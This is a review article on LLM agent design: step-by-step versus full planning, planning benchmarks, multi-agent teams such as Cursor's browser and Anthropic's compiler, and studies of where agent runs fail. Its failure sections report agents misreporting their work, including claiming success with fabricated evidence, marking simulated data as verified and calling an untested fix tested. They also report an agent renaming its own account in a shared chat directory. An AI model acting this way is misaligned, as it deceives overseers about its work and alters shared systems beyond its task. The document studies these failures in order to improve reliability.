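*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026), highlighted by Chen and colleagues, directly tests how far ahead an agent should plan. It gave four models 3,044 questions that require several searches of a database or Wikipedia. One version of the agent listed all its tool calls in advance and replanned only if a call failed, while the other chose one call at a time. Both had the same tools, examples and limits on calls and retries.

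One sample question is whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. With a full plan, the agent looks up Google's employees, finds Instagram's parent company, looks up the employees of "the company from step 2" and compares the numbers. The plan can refer to a result before anyone knows it, so missing facts don't always rule out planning ahead, but they do when they would change which steps the agent needs.

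The table shows the results for GPT-5-mini. The first four sets of questions use structured databases and the last uses Wikipedia.

| Questions | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, one step at a time | Input tokens, full plan | Input tokens, one step at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | 90.1% | 91.2% | 21,144 | 97,239 |
| GrailQA | 80.4% | 78.2% | 11,224 | 25,665 |
| WebQSP | 77.1% | 75.9% | 5,887 | 21,781 |
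| GraphQ | 70.4% | 70.2% | 13,725 | 27,189 |
| HotpotQA | 60.5% | 59.3% | 29,062 | 51,442 |

The two methods were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of 20 comparisons across all four models. Step-by-step planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as the other method. Questions that needed longer chains of calls or more parallel calls were harder for both methods, and step-by-step planning generally did no better on them.

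In the three exceptions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 15 to 17 points higher with full plans on GrailQA and GraphQ, while Qwen3-235B scored 10 points higher working one step at a time on HotpotQA.

Like the 2023 agents, Gemini repeated itself when it worked one step at a time. It made an identical call more than once on 29.3% of GrailQA questions, compared with 1.9% when it wrote full plans. Otani and colleagues suspect that writing out the whole remaining plan makes a model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing only the next step makes it easy to try the same thing again.

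These results support using full plans with replanning for well-defined lookups. They don't directly test planning in levels, because each plan was a list of tool calls with no subgoals above them. The agent replanned only when a call returned no valid result. A query that returned the wrong customer would not have triggered replanning, and neither would the silent deletions in the database example.

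Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to remain useful for tasks that involve exploration or an unpredictable environment. Chen and colleagues agree that the right choice probably depends on how uncertain the environment is, but say nobody has yet tested this cleanly.

### Can language models plan at all?

All these designs assume that a language model can write a workable plan. The best-known sceptics of this assumption have been Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues at Arizona State University. Their benchmark PlanBench includes Blocksworld, in which a model has to rearrange a few blocks into given stacks. Another version, Mystery Blocksworld, keeps the logic of each problem but disguises the wording. A conventional planning program handles both versions equally well, but a model that depends on familiar words does worse on the disguised one.

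In September 2024, the group's *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* compared ordinary language models with OpenAI's o1-preview, which the group called a large reasoning model (LRM). The ordinary models still did poorly on the disguised problems. The following month, *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reported that o1-preview solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. The group accepted this was a large improvement but found that performance dropped quickly on longer problems. A conventional planner, Fast Downward, solved all 600 disguised problems in about a quarter of a second each.

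Later language models have solved such problems, contrary to the claim that they can't. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 360 new tasks, some with hundreds of blocks, and used a separate program to check every plan. Their results now include Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

| Planner | Tasks solved, plain wording | Tasks solved, disguised wording |
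|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best conventional planner tested | 234 | 234 |

The models used no tools, and one of GPT-5's valid plans had 1,729 steps. Gemini identified four of the eight kinds of problem despite the disguised wording, so similar examples in its training data may have helped. But on the other four, it solved only seven fewer tasks with the disguised wording than with the plain wording. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, not only the shortest. Conventional planners still need far less computing power.

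Results still vary between models. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% to 99% of problems in each of four PlanBench sets without help. GPT-5.4 solved 7% to 49%, surprisingly less than the smaller GPT-5-mini, which averaged 77%. Differences in how much the models reasoned before answering might explain this. When GPT-5.4 translated the problems into a formal language for a conventional planner to solve, its scores rose to 90% to 100%.

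### Plans for people

Plans for people are harder to specify than block-stacking tasks. *TravelPlanner* (2024) asked agents to arrange trips. When the agents had to gather the information themselves, GPT-4 Turbo with ReAct produced an acceptable plan in only 0.6% of tasks, and the other models produced none. *Can We Rely on LLM Agents to Draft Long-Horizon Plans?* (2024) explains that a trip passes only if it meets every stated requirement, such as the budget, and every common-sense one.

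This strict test accounts for part of the low score. An agent that met each of ten independent requirements 60% of the time would meet all ten in 0.6% of trips. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reports that agents also lost sight of the whole trip while working on one subgoal, and lost track of requirements as the number grew. A hierarchy could make the first problem worse if its executor sees only the current subgoal. The same paper reports a score of about 10% for later reasoning models.

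On *TREK* (2026), a newer travel benchmark, GPT-5.6 produced a fully satisfactory plan 46.2% of the time across 533 trips that had a solution, and the median agent did so 6.6% of the time. GPT-5.6 was much better at producing a possible trip than the trip the person wanted. Its plans were free of invented facts in 94.9% of tasks and physically possible in 86.3%, but they met all of the traveller's stated and unstated needs in only 50.7%.

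Scores are higher on *MobilePA-Bench*, another 2026 benchmark, which tests planning agents on phone tasks. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score at 76.9%, and nine of the 14 models scored below 70%. The overall score also covers the use of tools and memory, so it doesn't measure planning alone.

Some researchers think critics have blamed planning for failures of execution. Sinha and colleagues gave models the entire plan for keeping a running total, and the models still made mistakes. The web task results in Plan-and-Act suggest the opposite. Nearly doubling the executor's training examples raised success by less than one point, while better plans raised it much more. The weak part was execution when the procedure was obvious and long, but planning when the agent didn't know the website.

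### Choosing a design for the database

A full plan suits the task of removing exact duplicates from 400 tables, because the steps are the same for each table and a script can check every result. The agent needs to replan only when a check fails.

To merge duplicate customers, the agent should explore before it commits to a plan. It could inspect the tables one step at a time without changing anything, find out how orders refer to customers, and then write a short plan. If a step fails, it can split that step into smaller ones. This uses more tokens than planning everything at the start, but an early wrong guess could damage the company's records.

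A separate planner probably helps less when one model can already do the whole job. On 361 desktop computer tasks, Li and colleagues' improved planner and executor beat the better of ReAct and ordinary plan-and-act by at most one percentage point. A strong model can plan in its own reasoning, which avoids errors in passing the plan from a planner to an executor.

A hierarchy may also hide the vagueness of a request such as "clean up the customer database". If the planner gives an executor only the subgoal of removing inactive accounts, the instruction is clear and the executor has no reason to question it. An executor that also saw the original request could at least notice that it doesn't mention removing accounts.

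## Does dividing the work among several agents help?

A team of agents can beat a single agent when the work splits into independent parts, but it often does worse when each step depends on the previous one. Teams of agents completed some very large projects in 2026, including a working compiler and a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In both projects, the agents could test their work automatically, which is rarely possible on loosely defined tasks.

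### Orchestrators, workers and peers

The orchestrator-and-workers design divides the levels of a plan among separate agents, each with its own loop and context window. The orchestrator splits the goal into parts, assigns each part to a worker and combines the workers' reports.

For the customer database, an orchestrator might ask one worker to find malformed addresses, another to find duplicates and another to list accounts with no recent orders. The workers can run at the same time and don't need to read each other's queries. But the orchestrator receives only what they report, so an omission can mislead it, as with HiAgent's summaries. Anthropic describes a similar problem when one agent hands a long job to a new one. The handoff must contain enough information for the new agent to continue, and it adds tokens and delay.

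Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team.

| Design | Who exchanges messages | How the team reaches its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | Nobody | A final step joins the agents' outputs without comparing them |
| Centralised | The orchestrator and each worker | The orchestrator checks the workers' results and combines them |
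| Decentralised | Every agent with every other | The agents debate in rounds until they agree |
| Hybrid | The orchestrator and each worker, and some workers with each other | The orchestrator combines the results |

### When a team beats one agent

The researchers tested nine models on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all from 2025. Every design had the same tools, prompts and total reasoning budget, so each agent in a team could do less reasoning than an agent working alone. The table shows average success across the models.

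| Benchmark | One agent | Centralised team | Independent team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial research) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across web pages) | 31.8% | about 32% | about 21% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 62.1% | about 56% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | 50.6% | 44.4% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34.4% | 27.8% | 35.0% |
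| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 28.2% | 17.0% |

Decentralised teams did slightly better than one agent on web research (34.7%) and office tasks (66.4%). Across all the team designs and benchmarks, the gains and losses almost cancelled out. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, so their smaller differences may be noise.

Financial research is easy to divide among agents. One worker can read regulatory news while others study company filings and the effects on operations, and the orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and covered less.

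The steps in PlanCraft depend on each other. A single agent made a stone wall in three actions, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the item. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and another do the crafting, although only the crafting agent was needed. The team used much of its budget on messages about the task.

The database job contains both kinds of work. Several agents can search for bad addresses and duplicates at once, as long as none of them changes anything. Merging two customer records is more like PlanCraft, because an agent has to move the orders out of the duplicate record before deleting it.

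Equal computing budgets make the comparison fair, but companies often add agents to use more computing. The results are therefore better evidence about how to divide a fixed amount of computing than about what ten times as much could achieve.

Coordinating several agents takes many extra turns. A single agent averaged 7.2 turns per task, compared with 27.7 for a centralised team and 44.3 for a hybrid one. Kim and colleagues estimate that with more than three or four agents, a fixed budget leaves each one too little to reason with. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found a higher limit in web development, where token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents, though this doesn't measure the quality of the software. Albayaydh and colleagues point out that the coordination problem is older than language models.

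### How errors spread through a team

In an independent team, one agent's mistake goes into the final answer because no agent compares the outputs. In a centralised team, an orchestrator may catch it. Kim and colleagues measured how often systems overlooked information they had already established. The rate was 16% to 25% for single agents, 24% for independent teams and 8% for centralised teams.

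Adding communication channels brought new errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages or conflicts over who should do a task, occurred at a rate of 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

The study reports that errors grow 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralised ones. The researchers estimated these factors from token use in the records of runs, as a measure of the extra work that errors cause. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's. Single agents already failed about half the tasks, so independent teams could not have failed 17 times as many. The token-based factors also did not significantly predict success once the researchers accounted for other features of the designs.

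Kim and colleagues also propose a rule of thumb that extra agents tend to bring no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. The rule matched 15 of the 16 combinations of model and benchmark in the software and command-line tests. If the rule is right, teams will become less useful for any given kind of task as models improve.

The statistical support for the rule is weaker than the researchers suggest. They call it their most robust finding, but the result that passed their stricter tests shows only that teams do better on tasks where single agents also do better. The result that captures the rule, that extra agents help less as the single agent's success rises, passed neither test. The averages also include exceptions. Decentralised teams improved performance on office tasks, where single agents already scored 62.9%, and centralised teams hurt performance on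 command-line work, where single agents scored 34.4%.

The researchers' full statistical model is more useful. It correctly predicted the best design for 87% of combinations that were not used to fit it, though these came from the same six benchmarks.

### A million steps without an error

A very different approach is to give each agent only a tiny part of the task. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues tried this on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Earlier research had found that leading models of the time failed beyond about six disks when they had to produce the whole solution.

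Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of gpt-4.1-mini, a small model that was not trained to reason at length before answering. Its input contained the rules, the positions of the disks, the previous move and a procedure for choosing the next one:

- If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise.
- Otherwise, make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk.

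The model returned a move and the new positions, and the harness passed these to the next call. Meyerson and colleagues describe each call as an agent, but an ordinary program, rather than a model, directed the work.

One error in a thousand moves would still ruin the solution, so the harness sampled several answers for each move and accepted the first to lead every other answer by *k* votes, with *k* set to 3.

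To see why this works, suppose that each answer is right with probability *p*, the answers are independent, and all the wrong answers are the same (the worst case). Whenever the wrong answer wins, it has exactly *k* more votes than the right one. Swapping every right and wrong vote gives a mirror-image sequence in which the right answer wins, and that sequence is (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵏ times as likely. The probability of choosing the right move is therefore

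P(step) = 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

and the probability of getting all *s* moves right is P(step)ˢ.

If the model picks the right move 99% of the time, the odds in favour of a single answer being right are 99 to 1. For an answer with a three-vote lead, they are 99³ to 1, or about 970,000 to 1. The table shows the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves.

| Lead required | Model is right 99% of the time | Model is right 99.9% of the time |
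|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no repetition) | Almost zero | Almost zero |
| 2 votes | Almost zero | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 98.9% | Over 99.99% |

At these accuracies, requiring one more vote of lead adds only about one call per step but multiplies the odds that the winning answer is correct by 99 or 999. With an error rate of roughly one in a thousand and a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

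Voting on complete solutions would have failed, because at that error rate almost no attempt would contain a million correct moves. Splitting the puzzle into single moves made it easy for the correct move to win each vote.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent, which was not quite true. The model occasionally gave long, confused answers in which it contradicted itself, and answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time. The harness therefore discarded answers that were over 750 tokens or in the wrong format, which reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong. One move still took 18 votes. In the published wrong answers for that move, the model had read one peg upside down and mistaken the bottom disk for the top one.

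### Why loose tasks are harder to vote on

The puzzle has several features that made this possible, and an unstructured task may lack all of them.

The researchers knew how to divide the puzzle and put the procedure in every prompt, so they acknowledge that they tested whether models can execute a strategy, not whether they can find one. In a small follow-up, they let gpt-4.1-mini split multiplication problems into simpler ones and vote on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, it solved every five-digit problem and about 95% of six-digit ones. This suggests that agents can sometimes find the steps themselves, although multiplication has exact answers, unlike loosely defined tasks.

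The puzzle's state is also small. The positions of 20 disks fit on a few lines and are all an agent needs to choose the next move. Before deleting a customer record, an agent may need to know about orders, unpaid invoices, a colleague's edits and the age of the last backup.

A program can compare two moves by checking whether they are identical. But two good plans for merging customer records may share hardly any words, so a person or another model would have to judge whether they agree.

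The most important condition for voting is that the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. When a request is vague, many samples from the same model may share a misreading. Suppose 60% of answers assume that "clean up" includes deleting inactive accounts, and the employee didn't want that. If the system samples until one answer leads by three votes, it would choose deletion 77% of the time, so voting would make the agent more consistent but also more often wrong.

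Voting can still suit some parts of a loosely defined task. For example, whether two records describe the same person is a yes-or-no question about a few lines of text. Once someone has defined what counts as a duplicate, voting could remove many careless errors.

### Cursor's browser

Much larger teams of agents have worked on software. Most of the evidence comes from companies' own accounts of their projects, which show what agents can build more clearly than how much each design choice helped.

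Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents at a time to build a web browser from scratch. Lin reported in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* in January 2026 that the agents had written over a million lines of code in close to a week. Lin explains in *Towards self-driving codebases* that several simpler designs had failed first.

| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| One agent with a long plan | It lost track of the work and often announced success too early |
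| Equal agents that claimed tasks in a shared file | They forgot to release the file, so 20 agents worked at the speed of one to three, and they avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, a lead agent, workers and a judge | The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan could not adapt quickly |
| One lead agent that planned, assigned and checked everything | It had too many duties, stopped assigning work and declared the project finished too early |

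The final design is a hierarchy with many levels. A root planner is responsible for the whole project and writes no code. It can create subplanners for parts of the project, and they can create their own. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and sends back a report with its results and concerns. Workers don't communicate with each other.

Cursor also changed models along the way, from Claude Opus 4.5 to GPT-5.1 and then GPT-5.2, which Lin found better at following instructions over long periods. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models rather than the hierarchy.

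Cursor's experience complicates Kim and colleagues' case for central checking. Its integrator agent checked and merged all the work, but hundreds of workers had to wait for it, so Lin removed it. Requiring every change to be free of errors also nearly halted the system, because many agents rushed to fix the same small fault. Lin instead accepted a low, steady rate of errors, and suggests a final repair pass before release. That is reasonable for an experimental browser that Cursor never intended for outside use, but it would be a poor way to edit customer records on a live system.

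The final system ran without human intervention and made about 1,000 code changes an hour at its peak, but people rewrote the instructions between runs. When the instructions were vague, a larger team carried them out on a larger scale. Agents told to implement the web's technical standards spent time on features that few websites use. They ignored speed until the instructions mentioned it, and they used outside code libraries until the instructions ruled out specific ones. An early version's structure could not be extended into a full browser, which Lin blames on the original specification.

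### Anthropic's compiler

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes an Anthropic project in which sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked without an orchestrator. They wrote a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced 100,000 lines of code for just under $20,000. The compiler could build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passed 99% of the tests in most standard suites.

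Each agent claimed a task by adding a file to a shared folder, then worked on its own copy of the code. This design resembles the one that failed at Cursor, but the agents locked separate tasks instead of one shared file, and the version-control program git stopped two agents from claiming the same task. The project also had hundreds of failing tests, so each agent could easily find a different problem to solve.

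Running 16 agents in parallel stopped helping when they tried to compile the Linux kernel. This was one large task, so all the agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved the problem with a test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault was probably in the files the agents' compiler had handled, and each agent could investigate a different set of files. The agents became useful again because a person had found a way to divide the task, which required a compiler that already worked.

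Nobody guided the agents during their sessions, but Carlini put most of the effort into designing their tests and environment. Carlini warns that the tests have to be nearly perfect, or the agents will solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so Carlini added stricter automatic checks.

The finished compiler still produced less efficient programs than GCC does with all its optimisations switched off. It also relied on GCC for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors, because its own code for that stage was over 60 kilobytes and the limit was 32. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

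### Larger teams later in 2026

Cursor followed up in July with a more controlled comparison, *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026). Two agent teams, one with an older design and one with a newer design, each built the database program SQLite from scratch. The newer team achieved similar quality at a fraction of the cost, which Lin attributes to better coordination.

In September, dozens of agents at Anthropic produced the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, one a computer can check step by step. In November, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported that 1,000 agents, the largest team so far, had reproduced the result using an early version of that model, general tools and a shared database.

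A thousand agents is far more than the three or four that Kim and colleagues considered practical, but their limit applied to small, fixed budgets and older models. A formal proof also suits a team unusually well, because mathematicians can divide it into smaller statements and a computer can check each one regardless of who wrote it or why. The project shows how far teams can scale when the goal is exact, but not that 1,000 agents could agree on what a vague request means.

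### A conventional planner in charge

Daneshi, Patra and colleagues, in *The Curious Case of Planning for Unreliable Agents*, propose using a classical planner as the orchestrator instead of a language model. A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a formally described starting point to a goal. Each action in the plan is then a job for an LLM agent.

In their 2026 demonstration, the planner planned a trip as high-level steps, such as booking a flight, a hotel and a taxi. An agent running Gemma4-31B, an open model, made each booking and chose details the plan left open, such as which flight suited the budget. It also received information about later steps so that it could avoid choices that would interfere with them.

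After every booking, a monitoring program checked for two kinds of failure. If a booking didn't go through, the system tried again. If the agent made a valid booking that conflicted with the plan, such as a flight that landed too late for the next step, the system updated its description of the situation and the planner wrote a new plan.

This approach is attractive because the planner follows its rules exactly. It applies every constraint throughout the plan and reports success only when the whole formal goal is met. Daneshi and colleagues also argue that language models are still poor at long plans, but that argument is weaker now that Gemini 3.1 Pro has rivalled the best conventional planner in Corrêa and colleagues' tests.

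A demonstration without a comparison can't show whether this makes agents more reliable. The planner also needs an accurate picture of the situation, which comes partly from agents that can be wrong. If an agent reports a booking that it never made, the planner will plan the next steps as if the booking existed. Daneshi and colleagues list detecting such mistakes as an open problem.

Someone also has to write the formal description. For the customer database, it would have to define an inactive account and require an agent to move the orders before deleting a record. Writing it takes time, and the planner would follow a bad definition as strictly as a good one. But a person would have to choose the definition before the work began, so a worker wouldn't have to guess it.

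## Where in a run do failures begin, and why do agents not correct them?

Failures usually begin early in a run, often with a false belief about the task or the system, and become visible much later. Before then, agents often have evidence of the mistake but do not act on it. The main studies of this problem were all published in 2026, although most of the agents they examined date from 2025 or earlier.

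### Faults, wrong states and failures

People use "error" for a mistake, the condition it leaves behind and the bad result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) separates these, following older work on dependable computing. A fault is the likely cause of a wrong state in the agent or its environment, such as a false belief or a badly altered file. A failure is an outcome that violates the task's requirements.

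Suppose an agent is cleaning a customer database. It finds that many accounts have no login date and concludes that their owners have never logged in, but the company only began recording logins last year. The misreading is the fault, and the false belief is the wrong state. The belief may stay in the agent's notes for 50 steps before the failure, when the agent deletes the accounts.

A check on the delete command would find nothing wrong. To catch the problem earlier, someone would have to test the belief, for example by finding out when the login records start. A fault doesn't always lead to failure, because the agent may correct the belief before acting on it.

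### The agent that renamed itself

One run from *TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark that simulates a software company, shows how ordinary steps can add up to a strange failure. The agent ran on Amazon's Nova Pro model. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. Wang and colleagues traced what it did:

1. It had logged into the company chat as an administrator. Instead of searching for Turner, it opened the page for managing users.
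2. Seven actions later, it had renamed its own account "Alex Turner", so the directory listed two people with that name.
3. It guessed two web addresses and ran two web searches, none of which helped.
4. It opened a private chat with a different colleague, Mike Chen, and wrote "Hi Alex", followed by its question.
5. It reported 81 times that it was waiting for Turner to reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes.

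The agent never copied the repository, and it never restored the account's name.

The agent went wrong when it decided to change the directory instead of searching it. This left a wrongly renamed account in a shared system. The agent then sent its question to Chen but assumed that Turner had received it. It had evidence of both mistakes, since the directory showed the duplicate name and the chat window showed Chen's. Wiping the agent's memory and starting again would not have restored the account's original name.

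### What 95 failed runs had in common

That is a single run by a 2024 model. Wang and colleagues looked for wider patterns in 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, taken from two public collections. All but seven of the runs came from Who&When, which records teams of agents answering questions that require web searches, files or code. Its runs use two systems: Magentic-One, which has an orchestrator and specialist agents, and CaptainAgent, in which a manager assembles a team for each question.

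An LLM, Claude, annotated the runs. A separate instance read each run in full and filled in a 38-field form, citing a specific step or line wherever the form asked for one. It had to identify the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure. No person repeated the annotation, so nobody knows how often a human would have agreed with it.

As a partial check, the researchers compared Claude's choices with the "decisive" step that people had already marked in each Who&When run, meaning the one whose correction would have prevented the failure. The two were within one step of each other in 59% of runs. Claude chose a later step in 11 of the 88 runs and an earlier one in 37, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the decisive step acted on. On the longer Magentic-One runs, the two were within one step only 45% of the time, so the exact positions are uncertain.

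Half of the faults in the Who&When runs occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length.

| How the trouble started | Share of the 95 runs |
|---|---|
| A wrong decision, despite adequate information | 42% |
| An invented fact, result or check | 26% |
| An observation misread or dropped | 11% |
| A bad handoff between agents | 8% |
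| A faulty tool or interface | 7% |
| A defective task description | 4% |
| A problem in an outside system | 1% |

Defective task descriptions are probably rare here because benchmark questions are written to have one right answer. Such descriptions presumably cause more of the failures on loosely defined work. Even with clear questions, a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs went wrong at the start because the manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task.

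In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the mistake before the failure appeared. In 60 of those 68 (88%), an agent had this evidence in its input and did nothing about it. Agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of those 60 runs, and in the other 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

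An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs. There was some response in 34 runs, usually a retry or a new plan, but none fully removed the wrong state and only four partly removed it.

The last result is less bad than it sounds, because all 95 runs had failed and the researchers recorded only faults whose consequences reached the failure. If an agent had corrected its false belief in time, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. In most of the 11 runs where Claude chose a later step than the human annotators did, the agent had repaired the earlier mistake and then failed because of another one. The study therefore describes uncorrected faults, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents correct them.

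### Why a new plan can restart the same loop

Magentic-One's orchestrator keeps a record of progress and can detect when the team is stuck in a loop. When it detected one, it usually wrote a new plan. According to Wang and colleagues, these plans typically changed the next step without checking the false assumption behind the loop, and the team was soon looping again.

Suppose an agent wrongly believes that a report is on a certain website. It searches the site and finds nothing, so it replans and tries the site's archive, then a different spelling of the title. Each new plan is still based on the belief that the report is there, because the planner works from the same notes each time, and those notes record the belief as a fact.

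To break the loop, the agent has to find out what the belief is based on, then check it or drop it. Going back to an earlier saved state often wouldn't help, because the agent would follow the same bad plan again. The researchers estimate that going back would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs.

They also use a simple model to show how much correction matters. At each step, an agent has a 3% chance of entering a wrong state, and once there, a 5% chance of failing irreversibly. If it never corrects itself, its chance of being in a correct state after 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it has a 25% chance at each step of correcting a wrong state, this chance rises to about 58%.

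An agent that never corrected itself would need to cut its rate of new mistakes from 3% to about 0.5% to do equally well, though these numbers are only illustrative.

### Crashes that people blamed on agents

Some failures had little to do with an agent's reasoning. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in the full Who&When collection, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which then crashed. In 25 of those 26 runs, the harness then printed a "final answer" that no agent had written.

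The people who labelled the collection had attributed 21 of those 25 failures to an agent other than the orchestrator, most often the web-browsing agent. Wang and colleagues found the crashes with a text search, so this result does not depend on Claude's judgement.

The agents might still have failed without the crash, since some runs already contained another serious mistake. But a developer who trusted the labels could spend months improving the web-browsing agent without fixing the crash. Researchers who use the collection to test automatic methods for identifying the component at fault would also mark some wrong answers as correct.

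### What symptom labels can tell a designer

MAST, a taxonomy that Cemri, Pan and colleagues published in 2025, sorts the failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Albayaydh and colleagues list its three main groups as specification issues, misalignment between agents, and verification failures.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Specification issues | Disobeying the task's requirements, repeating steps, not knowing when to stop |
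| Misalignment between agents | Not asking for clarification, withholding information, ignoring another agent's input |
| Verification failures | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly |

These labels describe symptoms. They are easy to apply and count, so a developer can use them to check whether a new version of a system stops prematurely less often than the old one, but they are much less useful for deciding what to change.

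Wang and colleagues labelled 44 of their runs "incorrect verification". The failure began with a wrong decision in 16 of these runs, an invented fact in 16, a bad handoff in six, a misread observation in four and a defective task description in two. A verifier has to look for a fact's source to catch an invented one, and it has to compare the task it is checking with the user's original request to catch a bad handoff. An additional verifier might not make either check.

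Cemri and colleagues published a run that shows details that the labels leave out. A system called HyperAgent was fixing a bug in Matplotlib, a plotting library, where a slider stopped other controls from working. The testing agent ran a script that opened an interactive window, but nobody operated the controls. The agent reported that the problem "has been resolved" and added that its output was "just an example". The planner then stated that the solution had been tested and ended the task.

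The MAST labels for this run are disobeying a role and withholding information. Neither label marks the step where the planner treated an example as a test result. A designer could intervene at that step, for instance by requiring a record of the test.

The MAST labels have better evidence of consistency than the causal analysis. Three people who applied MAST to 15 runs had an agreement score of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. An LLM labelled the full set of 1,642 runs. Wang and colleagues' records contain more of the information a designer needs, but they have no human agreement score yet.

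### Coding agents often go wrong within a few steps

In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied newer agents and included successful runs. They analysed 1,794 runs on 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, using three harnesses and seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations, and people checked and finalised them. The table shows the timing in the 1,184 failed runs.

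| Point in the run | Median step |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the mistake that decides the outcome | 7 |
| The agent has made its last chance of recovery worthless ("lock-in") | About 12 |
| The first visible sign of trouble appears | About 16 |
| The run ends | 27 |

Lock-in is the point after which the researchers saw no successful recovery, though recovery may still have been possible. Within individual runs, the agent had a median of only one step to recover, fewer than the roughly five steps the table seems to show. A fifth of the runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

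In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2 it tried to move into the repository's folder, but the command failed without printing an error. GPT-5 continued as if the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. It got no error message until step 23, when it tried to save its work to the repository.

In about 58% of the decisive mistakes, the agent ignored, forgot or misread information available to it. A lack of knowledge or skill caused 33%, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. The most common single cause, at 31%, was acting on an unchecked assumption.

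Agents often correct themselves. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs, but agents responded to at least one in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. That gap is probably exaggerated, because Zhao and colleagues counted responses in failed runs only up to lock-in, and many of the signals came later.

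After lock-in, agents stopped quickly in only 18% of failed runs. In another 24%, they mainly tried to repair the wrong problem, which accounted for 39% of all wasted steps. In 26% of failed runs, the agent at some point claimed success with made-up evidence, usually starting at lock-in or later, so fabrication here was mostly a response to failure. In Wang and colleagues' sample, fabrication was often the original fault, but nearly all of those cases came from CaptainAgent.

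### First mistakes and gradual failures

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in which models from several families, including GPT-5, repaired software, worked in a terminal or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run.

After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When the mistake caused no visible failure, they caught it on their own in only about one run in seven. Rahman and colleagues describe these figures as directional because they come from smaller samples.

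Bad actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, made up 45% of all mistakes, but about two thirds of them followed from something earlier in the run. Reasoning mistakes were rarer, but 69% of them did not follow from anything earlier. A developer who only counted mistakes would probably fix the commands first and leave the false beliefs that led to them.

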